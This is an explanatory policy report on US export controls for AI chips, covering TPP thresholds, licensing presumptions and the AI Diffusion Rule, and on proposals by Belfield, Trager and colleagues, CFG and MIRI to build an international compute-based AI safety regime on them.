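# Turning National-Security Chip Controls into a Global AI Safety Regime

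## What do today's chip controls do, and what would a safety regime do?

US export controls on AI chips limit which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times, always with China as the main target. Chips are a convenient point of control because training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of them or more, running for weeks or months, and only a few firms, chiefly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, can design the chips, make them or build the machines that make them. Chips are also physical goods, which a government can stop at a border far more easily than it can stop a digital file.

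Some researchers and AI companies want to use this hold on supply to make access to large amounts of computing power depend on meeting safety conditions, whatever the buyer's nationality. They worry less about which country has the most capable AI than about what such systems might do in anyone's hands, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

The security controls are the current export restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking tools, directed mainly at China. A safety regime is a proposed system in which every large buyer or user of AI computing power, including American firms, would have to meet safety conditions. Both work by restricting chips, which is why people hope to build a safety regime on the security controls. But the controls depend mainly on where the chips are going, while a safety regime would depend on how much computing power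 someone buys or uses.

### How an export licence works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which civilian and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, need a licence to leave the United States or to move between other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Under the *General Prohibitions*, which list what exporters may not do, a person needs no licence unless a rule expressly requires one. A licence may be required because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

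The Commerce Control List classifies items by code, with a set of technical limits for each entry. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created entry 3A090 for AI chips above certain performance limits and entry 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. The new licence requirement at first covered China. A year later, BIS extended it to 43 countries, by the count of Mondaq (2023), a site that publishes law firms' notes, because chips were reaching China through third countries. Under the eCFR's *Regional stability* section, the requirement also applies after a chip's first sale, to reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between owners inside one country.

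When a shipment needs a licence, officials decide under a review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published in advance. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In case-by-case review, they weigh the facts with no presumption either way. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations and kept a presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), including China. The presumption of denial also applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, wherever the chips would go, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm.

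Much of the controls' effect comes before anyone files an application, since few exporters spend time on a request that officials will probably refuse. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected the change alone to add about 100 applications a year. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, and BIS rules give Defense a particular interest in items controlled for "regional stability", the legal heading that covers AI chips.

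The Entity List bars named organisations, rather than whole countries, from receiving controlled goods without a licence. The October 2022 rule widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had listed between 2015 and 2021. BIS had listed four of them for work with supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear explosive activities, and five for building the fastest class of supercomputer while having military ties. It added 13 more Chinese chip and AI firms in October 2023 and made 140 further designations in December 2024.

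Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question, so the controls would have little effect if American law covered only goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product can fall under US jurisdiction even if it has no American parts and never passes through an American port, because it was designed with American software or made on American-designed equipment. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and a foundry in Taiwan makes it on machines that use American technology. If the chip exceeds the 3A090 limits, the foundry needs a licence from Washington to ship it to Shenzhen.

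Each version of the foreign-produced direct product rule covers only a particular combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Since 2023, the version for AI chips has used the same headquarters test as the review policy, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

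### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 needs a number that separates a chip for training large models from a chip for playing games. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP), which replaced a cruder product of bits and operations per second, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the step that neural networks repeat most. Chipmakers count it as two operations on their data sheets, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. It belongs in the formula because a chip can usually work about twice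 as fast on numbers half as long, so that speed alone would reward a manufacturer for quoting whichever format flattered or hid the chip.

Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip since 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840, which is usually rounded to 16,000. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (2 × 990 × 8).

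A chip falls under the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the limit, into the equivalent of a forbidden machine. A second part, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the entry if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware.

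These criteria test a chip's hardware and ignore what the chip is used for. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 products against them. CSET's *A Growing Yard* notes that an ordinary central processor would also need a licence if it exceeded the performance limits, although BIS probably did not have such processors in mind.

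Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in one or several data centres. In November 2026 BIS set a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP on the computing power that a data centre may provide without a licence to companies from restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

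### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the purpose of its October 2022 rule as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and named nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance among the uses it wanted to hinder. It gave the aim of the October 2023 rule as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lists as grounds for export controls military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and American foreign policy, including human rights.

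When BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024, it argued that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. AI safety researchers worry about both risks, but BIS cited them as reasons to keep memory chips from China. The rule put no duty on American companies whose own models might give the same help.

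The first chip-control rule took effect in October 2022. BIS revised the performance limits and widened the list of countries in October 2023, then added memory chips and more chipmaking tools in December 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set licensing terms for chip sales to most of the world, but from May 2025 the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) links the next change to a plan under which approved Chinese customers could buy some chips and the United States would receive a 25 per cent payment. BIS added the plan's access terms to its licensing policy in January 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule, which extended the controls to the renting of chips from data centres abroad and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

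### What a safety regime would require

No government runs a full safety regime, though several have enacted or tried parts of one. The conditions proposed for large buyers and users of chips are to report what they do, submit models for evaluation, keep models and chips secure, and accept limits on the largest training runs.

In October 2023, a US executive order told developers to report training runs above a set size. It also told cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast links between the chips, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) surveys the existing parts from a computer engineer's standpoint in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concludes that the order nonetheless proved such reporting administratively workable. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the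 order was not in force long enough for anyone to learn how a developer with something to hide would have behaved.

Evaluation and risk management have a firmer legal basis in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

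Security requires developers to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them has the model. It also requires chip owners to know who is using their chips. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, under which a cloud provider checks a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose before renting out large amounts of computing power. A customer turned away by one provider can still split its work among several others, so providers need to share what they know.

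Limits on training runs exist only as proposals. One that Ansari reviews, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, would combine a cap on operations with registers of chips and licences that the chips enforce. Its aim is pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems so that safeguards can keep up. Governments cannot yet rely on the hardware that such a cap would need.

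Regulators in existing regimes also depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking a reported training figure. Checking is hard partly because a safety threshold such as 10^25 operations counts the total computation over a whole training run, whereas TPP is a fixed property of a chip, listed on its data sheet. One H100 running at peak speed would need about 320 years to reach that threshold, so the sale of a single chip is almost no evidence of whether the duty will ever apply. A regulator has to learn how many chips worked together, on what, and for how long.

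### The two side by side

| | Security controls | Safety regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Exporters, resellers and foreign holders of controlled AI chips, with the heaviest restrictions on buyers from restricted countries | Every large buyer or user of AI computing power, American firms included |
| What triggers a duty | A chip above the limits in 3A090, together with a destination, parent company, listed organisation or end use that the rules name | The scale of use, such as a training run above 10^25 operations or a cluster above a set size |
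| What the duty is | Obtain a licence before shipping or transferring the chip; check the customer | Report training runs, submit to evaluation, secure models and chips, stay under any cap |
| Who sees the information | BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State; the law keeps most of it from the public | A regulator or safety institute; under a treaty, other governments or international inspectors as well |
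| What happens on breach | Fines or prison for the violator, a place on the Entity List, and a ban on further dealings with the goods | Fines in existing law; in some proposals, chips that stop working at the cap |
| Can a buyer comply its way to access? | Rarely, if its headquarters or parent is in a restricted country; usually yes elsewhere | Yes, since meeting the conditions is what earns access |

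Suppose a hospital group in Shanghai wants eight of Nvidia's newest chips, which are well above the H100 in TPP, to train small models that read X-rays. Under today's controls, its application would face a presumption of denial because of where it is headquartered, and better data security or a promise to publish its methods would not change that. Now suppose an AI company in Texas wants 100,000 of the same chips to train the most capable model in the world. It needs no export licence, because the chips never leave the country. Under a safety regime, the hospital group would probably fall below every threshold and have no obligations, while the Texan company would have to provide reports, evaluations and security measures before it began training, and might face a cap.

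The security controls thus depend mostly on who the buyer is, whereas a safety regime would depend on what the buyer does. The EAR does restrict some end uses. It has long covered work on nuclear explosives and missiles, for example, and the October 2022 rule added supercomputers in China. But BIS relied less on end use for China because of the country's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. BIS argued in the 2022 rule that this policy made it harder to tell which goods were meant for a forbidden purpose. Nationality is an easier test when officials cannot trust a buyer's account of its plans or check it later. A safety regime could not use that test because its duties concern conduct, which somebody would have to observe.

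Ansari sees the same weakness in the controls themselves. They assume that officials can confirm how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted firms from renting equivalent computing power, but in his view they don't provide the means to do any of these. He wrote in April 2026, before the rule on remote access, which now requires data centres to look into who owns their customers. This helps identify customers but does little to measure what they compute.

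The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the path that comes closest to earning access under the security controls. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, can now go to buyers in China and Macau after case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that the sale meets several conditions. The sale must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. The buyer must have physical security in place and screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from eight places, including Russia and Iran.

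Much of this resembles a safety regime in form, since a licence requires outside testing, customer checks and disclosure. BIS can evidently attach such conditions to a sale. But the laboratory only checks that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, and most of the other conditions protect American supply or keep particular users away. A Chinese developer could meet them all without evaluating a model or reporting a training run, and could still be refused.

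## What have people proposed to build on the chip controls?

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans that use AI chips as a reward for meeting safety conditions. Only governments that regulated their AI companies to an agreed standard could keep buying the best chips. Nuclear trade already works much like this. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, may export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets rules for nuclear sites and inspects them.

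In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that follow the standards of a new International AI Agency. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) model their proposal on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments, not airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet the organisation's standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries in a similar way. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

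The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, makes a more modest proposal in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, which it wrote for Italy's presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies. The paper proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC) to record who owns and uses large amounts of computing power. It leaves the job of controlling access to computing power to a body that might be created later.

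The most far-reaching plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff regard superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, possibly for decades.

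### Who would join first

Belfield would start with the supplier coalition. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Five governments could therefore set the terms for everyone else. Belfield expects them to want to, because a country that has regulated its own AI companies will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracts the same work by leaving it unregulated, just as governments dislike tax havens.

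Trager and colleagues propose that a few like-minded states start the regime and then admit others. Poorer countries that could not afford their own regulator could ask the international body to monitor companies for them. They also note that each great power might use international AI inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets. Nuclear and aviation bodies mostly avoided this problem, and in the nuclear case the great powers shared the goal of stopping other states from getting weapons. To reduce the risk in AI, national regulators would inspect the leading companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators.

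The G7 would help found the ICGC, but CFG wants it open to every country because it thinks coherent action is impossible without China. Scher and colleagues would include China from the start. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint US-China pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

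Under the proposed treaty, only the United States and China would start with seats on the Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have no seat at first, although the plan depends on their companies' machines and memory chips. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it. It already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, though it does not belong to the NPT.

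What each plan can offer depends on its founding members. The supplier governments can withhold chips as soon as they agree, but they don't include China, the main target of the security controls. A pact between Washington and Beijing would include both leading AI powers, but each would have to decide what it would trade away before it could use the threat of exclusion to bring the other in.

### What members would have to do, and what they would get

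Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would have to license the largest models, the companies that train them and the data centres where they are trained. The suggested thresholds are 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 data-centre chips for a building. Before training a model, a developer would send its regulator a description of the data, hardware and training procedure. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the model's risks. A data centre could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for the data-centre chips it bought.

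In return, the country's companies could sell AI products in other members' markets. The authors also suggest a way to keep members from shirking enforcement. Punishing a rule-breaker usually costs the government that does it, so each government hopes another will act. If a country had to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate, enforcement would happen by default, and members would have to act together to stop it. The authors concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

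Belfield would build on requirements that some governments had adopted by 2024, such as reporting large training runs and sharing safety test results. Later, regulators might require a risk assessment before training, audit data centres and decide whether a company may release a model. A developer that refused to comply would lose the right to gather large numbers of chips, even in its own country, and that penalty would have to come from domestic law rather than export licensing.

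ICGC members would only have to require owners of large clusters to report them and check every user's identity. Under CFG's proposal, the consortium would use this information to write standards. It would also study how unequal access to computing power holds back low-risk research in poorer regions. The other plans treat unequal access mostly as a matter of sharing benefits.

The MIRI draft would go much further, banning training runs above 10^24 operations, which Scher and colleagues place slightly below the size of the runs that produced leading models in 2025. The ban would start at the same size at which Trager and colleagues would begin requiring licenses. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A member could still run existing models, train small ones and buy new chips, and it would have some assurance that its rivals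 had also stopped large training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

### Counting the chips

All these plans involve some form of chip register, although Trager and colleagues make an international one optional. The current licensing system cannot provide such a register because its files omit the many chips that American companies buy and use in the United States.

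Belfield had proposed tracking chips in a 2024 report with Girish Sastry and other co-authors. In his version, each advanced chip would have a unique identity number, and companies would report every transfer from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its buyers. Auditors could inspect a random sample, since anyone planning a very large training run would have to divert many chips. He would require built-in features such as location verification only after these steps, and suppliers would refuse chips to states outside the agreement only after that.

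Scher and colleagues propose that governments register clusters instead of tracking every chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. They chose 16 by calculating how long a hidden cluster of that size would need for a forbidden training run. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster could train a small model quickly but not a large one.

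Smaller clusters are harder to find. The authors think intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s from its buildings, power lines and heat, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their timetable starts with the biggest sites on the first day and allows two years for the smallest. The draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for every covered cluster, so governments would miss it on this timetable. The delay is less serious because a few large sites hold most of the chips.

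A register shows where chips are, but inspectors also need to know how they are being used. Belfield expects his agency to start by comparing companies' published policies with their conduct, then try remote checks that don't reveal the content of the computation, and finally carry out on-site inspections. He points out that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

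The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would use inspectors, sealed cameras and power measurements from the start, and would switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor adequately. The "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues would leave part of the inspectors' job to the chips. Scher and colleagues describe both plans as attempts to prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it, but the MIRI draft could begin with inspectors in data centres, without waiting for new hardware.

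Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which nobody can inspect the way they inspect uranium. Belfield replies that training still needs expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. This holds for training but not for a finished model. As Trager and colleagues note, running a model takes relatively little computing power, so a state with few chips could still use a stolen or released model.

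Training may also need fewer chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^24 in a little over four years. They propose restricting research into better training methods, which would require governments to monitor scientists as well as chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if companies stopped needing more and more computing power.

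### What would happen to those outside

Belfield's proposal relies on chips becoming outdated quickly. A state that stayed outside the regime could keep the chips it had, but within a few years its companies would fall behind those with newer ones. If it later complied, members could start selling to it again. Belfield admits that exclusion would encourage smuggling and independent chipmaking, but answers that the security controls already do this and that most assessments have found little smuggling.

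That answer now looks weak, because Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The range is too wide to be very useful, but even its lower end is about the size of the cluster that the US government wanted cloud companies to report in 2023.

Belfield also expects resentment from states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but have no strong AI regulator. The NPT has long faced a similar complaint because it lets only some states have nuclear weapons.

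Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country that lost its certificate would lose access to members' markets, and to chips if members had adopted the export restrictions. One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. CFG sets no penalty for a country that stays out of the ICGC or sends it false figures.

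States outside the MIRI treaty would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its covered clusters. If a state was building superintelligence, Scher and colleagues propose responding with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, limited military strikes. They don't assume that economic pressure alone would work, because North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

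### Which parts of the present controls they would keep

The MIRI draft borrows the most from the American rules. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in "H100-equivalents", defined with the same TPP formula that BIS uses. Their limit of 16 H100s is about 253,000 aggregate TPP, while the limit in the November 2026 rule is 12 million, about 47 times as high. They also use the presumptions of approval and denial from export licensing, but make them depend on whether a state has joined the treaty. Controls on chipmaking machines would continue, and chip factories would also be monitored.

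Belfield would keep the restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools, and the cooperation between supplier governments that makes them work. He also wants to keep the high limits, because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and most buyers would not notice the agreement. Trager and colleagues envision an older kind of multilateral export group, whose members promise not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

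CFG builds on the 2023 US executive order, now revoked, and the EU AI Act, which does not create a register of chip owners. It leaves out export controls.

| | CFG | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | G7 states; open to all | A group of like-minded states | The supplier coalition | The United States and China |
| What a member must do | Make owners report large clusters and their users | License large models, developers and data centres | Regulate the largest training runs and track chips | Ban runs above 10^24 operations, house clusters in monitored sites, restrict research |
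| What it gains | Shared data and a say in standards | Access to members' markets, and possibly chips | Continued access to the best chips | Monitored use of chips, new supplies, assurance about rivals |
| How others check | Owners' reports | Audits of governments, which inspect their own companies | Chip register, remote checks, later inspections | Inspectors, cameras, chip register, intelligence services |
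| What happens to defectors | Not specified | Loss of certificate and market access | No new chips until they comply | No chips, then sanctions and possibly force |
| What it reuses from the security controls | Nothing | Export restrictions, as an option | Chip and tool restrictions, supplier cooperation | TPP, licensing presumptions, tool restrictions |
| What it leaves thin | How a register would lead to control over access | What chips a certified rival could buy | Who would assess China and lift its restrictions | When American controls on China would ease |

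### From a list aimed at China to a condition for everyone

To turn the security controls into a safety regime, governments would have to replace the headquarters test with one that a Chinese buyer could pass and an American buyer could fail. The proposals devote much less space to this change than to thresholds and inspections.

In a footnote, Trager and colleagues write that certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because other factors also determine the existing restrictions. China could therefore pass every audit and still be unable to buy the chips. It might join the certification regime anyway to protect its exports of AI products, but the security controls would give it no reason to. The certification requirement would mainly affect countries that can buy chips freely now, such as India.

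Belfield's proposed agreement offers China more. When critics call it hostile, he answers that the existing controls cut off all access to advanced chips, while his agreement would at least provide a way to regain it. That contrast has weakened since January 2026, when BIS opened a path for H200 exports to China that requires no safety commitment from Chinese developers.

His offer also depends on the International AI Agency's judgement of who complies, and he thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because they fear Chinese spying. Beijing would then have to open its data centres to a body whose rules it had not helped to write. Belfield replies that governments do not have to decide soon. They can keep strengthening the controls for their own reasons and retain the option of using them for safety later. That option loses value if China learns to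 make competitive chips in the meantime, which he expects to take years, if not decades.

The United States is hard to bind for a different reason. The penalty in Belfield's agreement is losing imported chips, which is hard to use against a country that designs most of them. In principle, Taiwan could stop making American chips, or the Netherlands could stop supplying the chipmaking machines. But Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could risk withholding such resources to force their way into an American AI project, because they depend on the United States for their defence. So an American president who ignored the agency would probably still receive chips.

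CFG hopes that bodies with wider membership, such as the G20, would bring China and India into the ICGC. It does not explain why China would report its clusters to governments that restrict its chip supply, or how the later body would decide who may buy chips.

Under the MIRI draft, China would be a founding member, so chip sales to Chinese buyers would move from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, even between members. Without this rule, a country could join, build its own chip industry and leave. Washington could keep blocking machine sales to China, but Beijing would gain the same veto, so a Dutch company would need its consent to ship a machine to a factory in Arizona.

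Scher and colleagues are less clear about how to reach their proposed treaty. For now, they recommend keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, improving export controls, and setting up hotlines with China. Their staged plan starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. By the second stage, each country would tell the other where its data centres are and how much capacity they have. The plan does not schedule any easing of the American controls before the treaty takes effect, so China would disclose its data centres while still under them.

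The authors answer that leaders who understood the danger would want the treaty for its own sake, though they accept that too few do at present. If they are right, fear of superintelligence would lead China to join, and the chip controls would mainly keep countries outside the treaty from continuing to develop it.

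## What happened when Washington tried to set conditions for nearly every foreign buyer?

Every plan that uses chips as a reward assumes that suppliers can attach conditions to sales almost everywhere. The United States has tried this once, acting alone. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips from some 40 countries to the whole world, and offered larger quantities to buyers who accepted security conditions. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and drafted its own worldwide scheme. It withdrew that draft in March 2026 and adopted a narrower rule in November 2026.

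The first two schemes show which conditions officials wrote, who objected, and which parts the government kept. No buyer ever had to comply with them, so they provide no evidence on whether conditions on chip sales make AI safer.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted buyers by location and by where their ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: ten members of the European Union plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers based there could generally get chips without a licence once they had certified that, without BIS's permission, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model using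 more than 10^26 operations.

BIS said it chose these partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Neither reason concerned how a government regulated AI.

Nothing changed for the restricted countries. Everyone else fell into a middle group, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at about 120 countries. The group included Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland. Its buyers had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit.

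| Route for the middle group | Limit in aggregate TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million per country | 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre companies | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, for each company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

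Officials would presume approval of ordinary licences until a country reached its limit, and refuse them after that. Even for small orders, the buyer had to certify that it had stayed under the annual limit, and the exporter had to tell BIS about any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s.

BIS set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. It justified this partly on safety grounds, writing that a staged spread would leave time for "the development of safety mitigations" before the largest clusters and most advanced weights reached the rest of the world. But the limits paced development in only one part of the world and did nothing to slow American developers, whose models would create the risks.

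### The approved data centres

A company in the middle group that wanted more than a share of its country's limit could apply to become a "validated end user", a pre-approved buyer that needs no separate licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule split it into a national authorisation for companies from the middle group and a universal one for companies from the United States and its 18 partners.

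A company with universal authorisation could build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the favoured group, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Applicants had to disclose any sales to or contracts with government and military organisations in the restricted countries, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State would help review applications. If one firm owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. A company with universal authorisation had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre. Under the codified conditions that CustomsMobile reproduces, it also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could add conditions before the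 company entered a new country.

BIS wanted the tight limits on ordinary licences to push companies towards this programme. The programme resembles the schemes proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, but the Diffusion Rule's checks covered the protection of chips and the vetting of customers. Although BIS promised chips to buyers that met "robust security and safety standards", it discussed theft, diversion and misuse when explaining the programme, and did not mention testing the models that buyers would train.

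### The control on model weights

The rule also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. By default, BIS would deny licences to send these weights outside the favoured group. It argued that even one diversion could do extreme harm, because a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights could have the model's full abilities permanently. It added that weights are easy to copy and send, so leaks are more likely and hard to contain. BIS separately noted that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

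BIS extended the entry to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A French developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips could have sent the weights to its own branch in Brazil if the branch met specified security requirements. It would have needed a licence from Washington to give them to a Brazilian company.

The control had two large exemptions. It did not cover weights that a developer had published, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also did not cover closed models weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. This threshold would have risen as open models improved. The Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, would have decided which published model was the strongest. BIS deliberately left developers free to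 sell access to any model over the internet.

The weights control was the part of the rule closest to a safety condition. It applied based on the scale of training, as a safety regime would, and required protection against theft. BIS also relied on a safety institute to set the boundary. But a developer could escape the control by publishing a dangerous model's weights. The control also kept valuable trade secrets from foreign competitors, and BIS described weights as intellectual property.

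The worldwide licence requirement also gave BIS information about where chips were and who used them, which safety researchers would want it to have. The geographic quotas and the one-generation lag mostly protected the American lead, as BIS acknowledged when it cited the statute that treats technological leadership as part of national security. A developer in Warsaw could not have raised its limit even by testing its models more carefully than a developer in Texas.

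### The objections

Nvidia, whose sales the limits would have reduced, attacked the rule the day it came out. In a blog post quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), the company called it "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that a measure presented as "anti-China" would do nothing for American security. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a statement that the rule would help keep the most advanced AI out of adversaries' hands while sharing its benefits with partner countries.

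Nvidia was right that most of the new restrictions fell on countries other than China, since Chinese buyers already faced a presumption of denial. But the rule could still have helped enforce the controls on China. BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and a worldwide licence requirement would have let it examine large orders from any country.

The rule put many friendly countries in the middle group. This was especially awkward for the European Union, a single market, because only ten of its 27 members were on the favoured list. A German data centre would have needed BIS's permission to rent a Polish company enough computing power to train a model above 10^26 operations, but not to rent the same amount to a French one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American allies were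 protesting when the Trump administration took up the question. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had logged 67 public comments by mid-May.

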